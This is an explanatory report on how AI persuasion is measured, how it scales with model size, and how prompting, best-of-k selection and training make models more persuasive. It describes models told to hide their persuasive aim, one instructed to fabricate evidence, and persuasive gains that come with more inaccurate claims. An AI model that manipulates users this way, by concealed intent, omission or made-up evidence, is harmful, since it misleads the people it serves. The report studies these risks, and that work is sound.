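# How AI influence on users could grow with persuasive skill and better user modeling

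## What influence on a user means and how experiments measure it

An AI system influences a user when it changes what the user believes, how they judge things, what they want or what they choose, whether or not anyone intended the change. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do this through their answers. Influence is not wrong in itself. Almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), and people can consent to it, for instance by asking a recommender system to steer them toward learning more mathematics.

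The concern about this influence is that assistants will shape their users' preferences more strongly as they become more persuasive and form better user models. A user model is whatever a system represents about the particular person it is talking to.

Persuasion is one of several kinds of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which works through biases and mental shortcuts or through misrepresentation. Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion"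 for the rational kind. Most research on AI uses the broad sense, because a system told to change minds will usually mix rational persuasion and manipulation.

### Where an assistant's persuasive skill comes from

The software behind an assistant is a language model, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, they run a huge collection of text through the model, which learns to predict how the text continues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The amount of calculation involved, called compute, grows with the size of the model and the quantity of text. In post-training, which includes all later training, developers may give the model examples of good conversation to imitate or reward it for replies that human raters prefer. For a decade, most improvement came from larger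 training runs, but recent gains have come more from post-training and from extra computation when the model answers.

A model can acquire some skill at persuasion without anyone intending it. People write a great deal of text to convince others, and a model that learns to predict such text also learns its arguments, rhetoric and emotional appeals. In their research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) add breadth of information as a second source of this skill. A model has processed more facts and points of view than any one person could read, so it may well have a reply to an obscure version of a conspiracy theory that a human opponent would be hearing for the first time.

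A persuasive AI system can change users' beliefs without being instructed to. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) use the term "AI persuasion" whenever a system changes what its users believe, and they deliberately leave intent out of the definition. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking in 2022 whether the company's conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, although Google had not wanted it to convince him of anything.

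A system's influence can therefore differ from its persuasive skill, which is the change it can produce when its output is meant to persuade, with the audience and setting held fixed. A mediocre system may have a good deal of influence if millions of people consult it every day, while even a very skilled one has none on a subject its users never bring up.

### Belief, attitude, preference and behavior

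Suppose a user who is leaning toward a large gasoline car asks an assistant which car to buy, and the assistant recommends a small electric one. The user may come to think that the electric car costs less to run, which is a belief and is either true or false. The user may also come to view the electric car more favorably. This is a change in attitude, meaning a person's overall evaluation of a thing as favorable or unfavorable. If the user now ranks the electric car above the gasoline one, their preference has changed, and if they go on to buy it, the purchase is behavior.

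The third of these needs the most careful definition because the argument is about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers one thing to another. Such a ranking can change because the person's beliefs change, or because their values or tastes do. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities may well stop preferring it if they lose that belief, while caring just as much about healthy teeth. Similarly, the car buyer who learns about running costs still wants cheap travel and has found a better way to get it. But a buyer who, after months of conversation with an assistant, cares less about cost and more about impressing the neighbors wants something new. Preference shaping means this second kind of change, in what a person wants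 rather than in what they believe about how to get it.

Most experiments on AI persuasion cannot distinguish a change in what people believe from a change in what they want. They ask people how far they agree with a statement and treat the answer as a measure of attitude. Burtell and Woodside cite an older, stricter usage from psychology, in which such an answer is an opinion and an attitude is a tendency to approach or avoid something. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured support for a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Its survey asked whether the government should provide one, whether the respondent would support a payment of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on. A person could change their answers to the first two questions after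 learning about costs or effects on work, while the third comes close to a statement of values. The researchers combined the three into one index, which is a sensible way to measure support for the policy, but a rise in the index is only indirect evidence that anyone's wants have changed.

People do not always act on a changed opinion, so experiments need to measure behavior separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and behavior. Participants talked with an AI model about one of eight real British petitions, and they counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and clicked to sign. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that most increased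 support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 combinations, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. A plausible reason for the weak correlation is that attitudes in the study moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had.

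### The standard experiment

Nearly all measurements of AI persuasion use the same basic experimental design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant first rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to talk with a model instructed to argue for the position, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the position again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

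Random assignment lets the researchers draw conclusions about cause. Because chance alone decides who talks to the persuader, the groups start out alike, on average, in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. A difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance must therefore come from what the groups did differently. The first rating makes the estimate of the effect more precise, though it is not needed to establish cause. People who began at 80 tend to finish near 80, and accounting for this in the analysis leaves less unexplained variation, which makes the effect easier to detect.

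In an invented example, two thousand people, split into a persuaded group and a control group, rate the statement that the government should subsidize electric cars. Both groups begin with an average of 50. After the conversations, the persuaded group averages 61 and the control group 52. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two, 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points. The persuaded group's full gain of 11 would overstate the effect, since the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because answering a question makes people think about it. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar effect, 9.4 points, for the average condition they tested. An effect of 9 points is an average over people, so it could mean that everyone moved 9 points or that one person in ten moved 90 and the rest didn't move.

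Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages, and a small difference in points can be a large difference in percent. In the same study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the model moved it by about 10. The researchers report the difference as 2.94 points and also as 41%, which is its size relative to the message's effect.

Other studies report results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare results across scales of different lengths. Figures from an experiment by Velez and colleagues show how to convert between standard deviations and points. In one arm, participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of basic income. The conversation moved them 0.49 points on a five-point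 scale, or 0.36 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was 0.49 ÷ 0.36, about 1.36 points. A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of four points, so the standard deviation was about 34% of the range, or 34 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With that spread, the 9 points in the invented example equal about 0.26 standard deviations, and the 0.36 standard deviations in the real experiment equal about 12 points.

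Conversions like this are rough because the standard deviation varies with the question and the sample. If people mostly agree on a question and the standard deviation is 18 points, the same 9-point shift would be half a standard deviation.

Velez and colleagues also reported their result in a third way, treating the item about $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal and counting every neutral or opposed answer as a vote against. On that measure, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points toward the side argued for in the conversation. The number is larger than 12 partly because even a small change in opinion counts as a full vote if it moves someone between yes and no, while other changes don't count at all. In studies of giving where participants may donate part of a £1 bonus, one percentage point is a penny per person.

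These numbers are all estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 figure, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.305 to 0.412.

### What the control group should do

A control group can skip the conversation or have one about something else. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their control group chat with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the control conversations were about impressions of autumn.

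The control group has a neutral chat so that the experiment can separate persuasion from the side effects of chatting. Ten minutes with a friendly, fluent program may put people in a better mood, tire them, or make them warmer toward whatever the program seems to stand for. These changes would count as persuasion if the control group did nothing, but they cancel out when both groups chat, leaving only the effect of the attempt to persuade. This matters most for outcomes such as donations, where a pleasant conversation on any subject might make people more generous. A control group that does nothing is still useful for measuring the total effect of a persuasive chatbot on people who would otherwise have talked to nobody, because that total should include the changes in mood and warmth.

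Neither kind of control accounts for participants who guess what the researchers are hoping for. Someone who has just read ten minutes of argument for a policy can tell which answer would please the researchers, unlike someone who has chatted about autumn. Follow-up surveys are the best answer to this problem, because a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the human comparison experiments and could still detect some of the AI's effect, although most of it had gone.

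### An accurate answer that changes a mind

The assistant gives the car buyer a dozen accurate facts about prices, running costs and range, and the buyer switches to the electric car. This is both influence and persuasion. It also appears to be rational persuasion as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, because the answer is likely to change a belief, preference or behavior and does so by providing relevant facts.

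Suppose the buyer had also mentioned living in a third-floor apartment with street parking, and the answer left out the difficulty of charging a car there. Every sentence in the answer would still be true. Whether it would count as manipulation depends on whether omitting something can misrepresent it, and Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no clear line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same worry about nutrition labels, which are accurate but may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste.

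One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits the case fairly well, because the buyer sees each fact but doesn't see that others were left out, unless the buyer's persuasion knowledge (what a person believes about when and how others try to persuade) leads them to ask what is missing. The definition works less well in general, because people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are visible.

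No reply can contain everything, but that does not by itself excuse a deliberate omission. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. It also matters what the assistant knew. If the buyer had never mentioned the apartment, the same answer would be honest advice that turned out badly. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy.

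So the verdict depends on what the assistant left out and why, and a 0-to-100 rating measures neither. An experiment would record the same 9 points for the full answer and the slanted one. Researchers can also check the content, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the 2025 study when they rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims their models made. Such a check finds false statements, but it would miss the omission in the answer about the car.

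## How persuasive effect changes with model size

If larger training runs make language models more persuasive as well as more capable, the models' influence could grow with each generation even if nobody is trying to build a persuasive model. The ideal test would use models that differ only in pretraining compute. Researchers would give them the same post-training and instructions, have them argue for the same positions with similar people, and measure how the persuasive effect changes as compute rises.

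People often describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 0.5 billion × 2.4 trillion = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations.

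### Seventeen models in conversation

Part of the conversation study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025 comes closest to the ideal test. They measured the persuasive effect of 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to pretrain, about 64,000 times as many as the smallest. The study's three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of different people was 42,357.

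Ten of the 17 models were Qwen and Llama versions that anyone can download and train further. The researchers gave all ten the same post-training, using 100,000 ordinary conversations from an existing dataset. The other seven came with their developers' own post-training, which varies by company and is largely secret.

Across all 17 models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the ten models with identical post-training, it rose by 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among the developers' own versions, the estimate was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), and because the interval includes zero, there was no reliable trend.

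That last interval includes zero, but it also includes 1.59 and 1.83, so on its own it doesn't show that size stops mattering once a developer has finished a model. A direct comparison of the two groups put the developers' slope 1.39 points below the other group's, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, so the slopes probably differ, though perhaps not by much. Differences in post-training are the likely reason. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved opinion by 8.45 points, although GPT-4o had used roughly 15 times the compute. In the third, Grok-3 moved opinion by 9.05 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.50, although GPT-4.5 had used less than half as much compute. These compute figures are outside estimates, since the companies don't publish them, and errors in them would also make any trend harder to detect.

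The line that the researchers fitted to all the models is

E = 1.39 + 1.59 × log₁₀ C

where E is the persuasive effect in percentage points and C is pretraining compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The logarithm counts factors of ten: log₁₀ C is 2 when C is 100 and 3 when C is 1,000. For the largest Llama model C is 36,450, which has a logarithm of 4.56, so the line gives 1.39 + 1.59 × 4.56 = 8.64 points. The measured effect was 8.70. The constant 1.39 belongs to the first experiment, and the fit puts effects in the third about 0.9 points higher at the same compute.

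The table compares the line with some of the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in the first experiment.

| Model | Post-training by | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Measured effect (pp) | Effect on the line (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | researchers | 7.2 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | researchers | 168 | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | researchers | 720 | 5.24 | 5.93 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | researchers | 1,296 | 6.26 | 6.34 |
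| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | developer | 1,296 | 8.68 | 6.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | researchers | 6,300 | 7.95 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3 405B | researchers | 36,450 | 8.70 | 8.64 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | developer | about 38,100 | 8.43 | 8.67 |

Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5-72B have nearly the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama on five times as much text, and Llama was more persuasive. This is consistent with training compute mattering, not just parameter count, although the two model families also differ in other ways.

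### Extending the line

When two models are compared, the constant drops out:

E₂ − E₁ = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

Doubling the compute therefore adds about half a point, and each full point requires 4.3 times as much compute. A tenfold increase adds 1.59 points. A hundredfold increase adds about 3.2, which would raise a leading model of early 2025 from 10.6 points to just under 14. Moving from 10 points to 20 would take 6.3 tenfold increases (10 ÷ 1.59), or about two million times the compute. That would take more than twelve years if developers multiplied their training compute by ten every two years.

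The compute needed to raise the persuasive effect from 10 to 20 points depends heavily on the slope. At the top of the slope's 95% interval, 2.13 points per tenfold increase in compute, the increase takes about 50,000 times as much compute. At the bottom, 1.07 points, it takes about two billion times as much. Both figures assume that the straight line continues far beyond the models it was fitted to, which is doubtful for several reasons.

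One problem is that the line mixes size with post-training. The developers' versions are mostly toward the large end of the range, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the developers' extra post-training. For example, Qwen1.5-72B and Qwen1.5-72B-chat in the table have the same pretraining, but the chat model, which is the developer's version, was 2.4 points more persuasive. The line predicts a gap that large from 33 times the compute. The slope of 1.83 avoids this problem, and at that slope, going from 10 to 20 points takes about 290,000 times the compute. But the largest model used to estimate that slope had less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute, and all the models used had fairly light post-training.

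The gain per tenfold increase in compute may also be shrinking already. The Llama models gained 2.7 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, or about 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, but only 0.75 points between 70 and 405 billion, or about 1 point per tenfold increase. Both figures are uncertain enough that a straight line could still be right. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve to the ten models with identical post-training. It predicted left-out results somewhat better than the line did, but by less than two standard errors, so they kept the line. If the curve is closer to the truth and flattens at the top, two million is an underestimate.

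A persuasive effect measured on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot grow forever. In the third experiment, people who had talked with a model told to rely on facts and evidence finished with an average rating of 74.5, so the average could have risen by at most another 25.5 points. A straight line does not reflect this limit, and growth would presumably slow well before reaching it, because the people who are easiest to persuade will already have moved. The researchers add that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

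Finally, the data end with models available in May 2025, and the formula leaves out the main sources of recent progress, which are post-training and extra computation while the model answers. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. So the figure of two million is best read as applying to size alone. It implies that making models bigger is a very slow way to double their persuasive effect, but it can't be used to predict when persuasive AI will reach 20 points by other means.

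### The earlier studies of single messages

Earlier studies had people read a single piece of writing instead of conversing with a model. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* compared three generations of Claude models in two classes, one compact and one larger and more capable. Within each class, every generation was more persuasive than the one before. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from arguments by human writers. Anthropic called this pattern a scaling trend, but new generations usually differ in training data and post-training as well as size, so the comparison cannot show which of these made the models more persuasive.

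Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, came closer to isolating the effect of model size. They gave the open models in their sample the same brief post-training, then had all 24 models write a total of 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues. In an experiment, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion after reading one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or, in the control group, nothing. A model of average size in the sample moved opinion by 5.77 points.

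The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The study described this as sharply diminishing returns, and its 2025 journal version added "diminishing returns" to the title, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The later conversation study emphasizes that persuasiveness increases with scale, but both found that it climbs quickly with model size and then flattens, which appears as a steadily rising line when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

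Results also varied a good deal between issues. Messages about affirmative action had little effect, and larger models were only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones. Messages about healthcare for veterans had a much larger effect, and model size made much more difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues then investigated why larger models did better. They found that a model's persuasiveness was predicted by its "task completion" score, which measured from 0 to 3 whether it wrote legible text, kept to the issue and argued for the right side. Models that scored 2 or less had an estimated persuasive effect of about zero. When they adjusted for this score, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

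On this account, larger models were more persuasive only because they wrote muddled or irrelevant messages less often. The leading models already had perfect task-completion scores, so the researchers expected that further increases in size would soon stop making single messages more persuasive. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the trend itself. The researchers had not preplanned the analysis. Task completion also rises closely with size, so the two are hard to separate with only 24 models, and the score may partly be a proxy for other abilities that grow with size. Nearly every good model gets a perfect score, so the test also cannot distinguish a competent argument from an excellent one.

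### Whether conversation changes the picture

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that increasing model size may increase persuasion more in conversations than in single messages, because in a conversation the model has to follow what the other person says, answer objections and keep finding relevant points for several turns.

The two slopes alone don't show this. The single-message slope is the steeper one, at 2.9 points per tenfold increase, but that increase is in parameters rather than compute, and the models that could barely complete the task would have pulled down its lower end. A more useful question is whether size still helps a model that can already write a decent argument.

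Results for Qwen1.5-7B, which was tested in both studies, suggest that model size matters more in conversation than in single messages. With single messages, neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than this much smaller model. In conversation, Qwen1.5-7B moved opinion by 5.44 points, while Llama 3 405B, with the same post-training, moved it by 8.70. The studies used different countries, issues and large models, and the lack of a significant difference in the single-message study doesn't prove that the models were equally persuasive. Still, the gap of more than 3 points makes it unlikely that a model with 7 billion parameters is already close to a ceiling on persuasion in conversation.

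Coherence could still account for part of this gap, because a small model that can write 200 coherent words may lose track of a conversation over seven turns. Knowledge probably matters too. Among the models with identical post-training, the larger ones made a higher proportion of accurate claims, as one would expect if they had more facts to draw on when someone disagreed.

### Newer models

Research on newer models mostly compares them by company, generation or overall capability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models from 2025 in conversations with American participants. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. In the first of two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people who supported cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 22.4 percentage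 points, and Grok 4 raised it by 18.8. These changes in the share of supporters are not comparable with the average shifts in rating above.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main reason is that all the models they tested beat campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study with an older Claude model had found no clear difference. This is evidence of progress between generations, but as in Anthropic's 2024 comparison, size and post-training changed together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes human experiments by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics. More capable models persuaded people more often, and advanced reasoning models did especially well. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to post-training, so these experiments also link persuasion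 to capability without isolating the effect of size.

None of these studies repeats the most useful part of the 2025 design, which was to compare models across a wide range of sizes using a single kind of post-training. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against skilled people in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinion by about 13 to 14 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for leading models in the earlier study. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the models, because the 2026 experiments used the most effective known instructions and issues that expert debaters had picked as the easiest to argue.

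## How training and prompting make a model more persuasive

A developer can make an existing model more persuasive, without building a bigger one, by training it further on records of persuasion or by changing the instructions it receives before a conversation. Both methods cost far less than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both in their 2025 conversation study. They use the term "persuasion post-training" for any post-training meant to make a model more persuasive.

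### Imitating successful conversations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples until its output resembles them. Here the examples were 9,270 conversations from the study's first experiment that had changed people's views more than expected. To select them, the researchers first excluded models that were less persuasive in conversation than a single written message by GPT-4o. A large change of mind may be due to the person or the issue rather than anything the model wrote, so they then predicted each remaining participant's final rating from the issue, the initial rating and traits such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the actual rating most exceeded the prediction.

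Two open Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, had an average persuasive effect of 7.3 percentage points without persuasion post-training. Fine-tuning them on these conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

A likely reason is that the outcome of one conversation is poor evidence of how good its arguments were. Someone may finish ten points above the prediction because they were already wavering, or because they misread the question the first time. If most of the gain above the prediction was luck like this, the chosen conversations were only slightly better than the rejected ones, and imitating them would have done little to make a model more persuasive.

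### Choosing the best of several replies

Best-of-k selection worked better. It uses a reward model to score candidate replies by how far the conversation is predicted to change the listener's mind by the end. The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that the model learned to predict the final result from the first turn alone, the first two turns, and so on. Training it to also predict the participant's next reply and their ratings of the conversation helped keep it from merely memorizing its training data.

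At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The persuading model did not change.

A rough calculation shows what such selection can achieve. Suppose that the persuasive value of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true values. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so

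expected gain per turn = ρ × 1.63 × σ

With 20 candidates the multiplier is 1.87, so adding more soon makes little difference. If the candidates are about equally good, σ is close to zero and picking the best one gains almost nothing.

Selection added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of the two Llama models, an increase of about a third. The 8-billion-parameter model went from roughly 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could make small open models highly persuasive and so avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

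Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the small model matched GPT-4o with the help of a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The reward model had to score a dozen replies at every turn. Anyone who wanted to avoid relying on OpenAI would need a good reward model built on an open model, which the study did not test, and tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes to train it on.

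Selection helped less with models that their developers had already post-trained. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which means a smaller σ in the formula. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same instructions and so varied less than if, for example, some had used a statistic and others a story.

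A developer's routine updates can affect persuasiveness more than either method, as shown by the 3.50-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size. The newer version, from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.76 points. Outsiders can't tell which change in OpenAI's post-training caused the gap or whether anyone at the company was trying to make the model more persuasive.

### Eight sets of instructions

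Before each conversation, every persuading model in the study received written instructions, called a prompt, to win the user over to a stated position, to push users who already agreed even further, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. The researchers then added one of eight strategies at random.

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no further guidance |
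| Information | Lead with facts, evidence and studies, especially ones the user is unlikely to know |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views and listen first, then argue |
| Storytelling | Tell short, emotional stories about particular people |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people hold the position |
| Moral reframing | Find out the user's moral values and present the position as serving them |
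| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut every objection |
| Mega | Mix any of the strategies above, as seems best |

The information prompt was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The second most persuasive prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which researchers have studied as techniques for human campaigners, did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

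This doesn't show that listening and storytelling are weak in general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see AI as less empathic than a human, which would weaken strategies that depend on rapport. Conversation length may also have mattered, because a model that spends the first few of about seven turns asking questions has fewer left for arguing.

### Counting the claims

The researchers attribute the information prompt's success to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o extract the claims from every conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Models made the most claims under the information prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 per conversation under that prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under the others.

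Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

The researchers compared three statistical models of people's final opinions to see how much of the overall pattern claim density could account for. The first ignored the experimental conditions, the second added the number of claims expected under each condition, and the third also added the best available prediction of each condition's effect. Claim density accounted for 44% of the third model's improvement over the first, and 75% among AI models with a developer's own post-training. These percentages describe differences between conditions, such as different prompts or AI models, not why one person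 changes their mind and another doesn't.

The study assigned prompts at random, so its results show that the information prompt made models more persuasive. It is less clear that the number of claims was the reason, because the same prompt also included instructions to use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case, any of which might help. An experiment that varied only the number of claims would test this more directly.

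The reward model's effect seems too large to be explained by the number of claims alone. Selecting replies with it added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for a gain of about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.32 points. Even if each claim added more than 0.30 points for these models, the reward model was probably also selecting replies that were better in other ways, perhaps because their claims were more relevant to what the person had just written.

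### The loss of accuracy

The study counts 81% of the models' claims as accurate, meaning that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored them above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose, as the table shows.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
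| Best-of-k selection, Llama models | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 pp (not significant) | +4.89 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp | −12.53 pp |

The information prompt also cut the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in the second experiment. The March 2025 GPT-4o averaged roughly 25 claims per conversation with the prompt and 10 without it, so its accurate claims rose from about 8 to 16 while its inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to 9 or 10. A model prompted to keep producing evidence seems to run short of accurate claims to make.

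Hackenburg and colleagues favor the view that the false claims in these conversations are a by-product of making so many claims. The false claims could instead be why the conversations persuade, since a made-up statistic can be as striking as its author likes. The researchers offer two tests of their explanation.

In one experiment, researchers told the largest Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, or about one extra false claim in every 40, and the model was, if anything, slightly less persuasive (−0.73 points, not significant). This is weak evidence about whether making up evidence helps persuasion, because the instruction barely changed the model's behavior. In a conversation with ten claims, even if a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, the extra effect would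 have been less than a tenth of a point, too small for the experiment to detect.

The other, more informative test covered all the conditions in the study. The researchers controlled for the total number of claims and found no sign that inaccurate claims predicted persuasion. So a false claim appears to persuade no better than a true one, but a listener who can't tell them apart may well be persuaded by both. A company that trained a model to persuade and ignored accuracy could unintentionally end up with a good deal of misinformation.

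### The most persuasive combination

The researchers also estimated the effect of a persuader using every advantage at once. They trained a statistical model to predict the average effect of each combination of AI model, post-training, prompt and personal information about the user. Personal information added little by itself. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects and checked how far those participants' views had actually moved. To keep the test fair, they predicted each conversation's effect from data that excluded that conversation.

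Attitudes shifted by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, the shift was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2, though opponents have more room to move on a scale that ends at 100. The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 26.5 for opponents.

These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points, so claim density explains the most persuasive combination's advantage much better than it explains the reward model's gains.

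The 15.9 points are the maximum only among the options this study tested, which did not include using the researchers' reward model to retrain the persuader.

### Reinforcement learning on human responses

Reinforcement learning retrains the persuading model itself. The model writes replies, a reward model or some other process scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These changes persist after training, so nobody has to generate and score a dozen candidate replies at every turn.

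The largest test on real people comes from advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite advertisers' text. They began with past ads that had appeared in several versions with the same image and audience but different wording. From pairs of these, a reward model learned to give the higher score to the wording that more viewers had clicked on. Reinforcement learning then trained the writing model to maximize

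r − β × D − α × L

where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, L is the length of the text, and β and α set the size of the penalties. Without the last term, the model tended to write ads that were too long.

For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate well-written ads. Advertisers with the new model had a click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) 6.7% higher in relative terms, so a rate of 3.0% would become 3.2%. Part of the increase may have come from having more ads to choose from rather than from better writing, since these advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their ads and Meta's system favors the versions that do best. A click is also a modest form of influence, and may reflect curiosity more than a change in what the person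 believes or wants.

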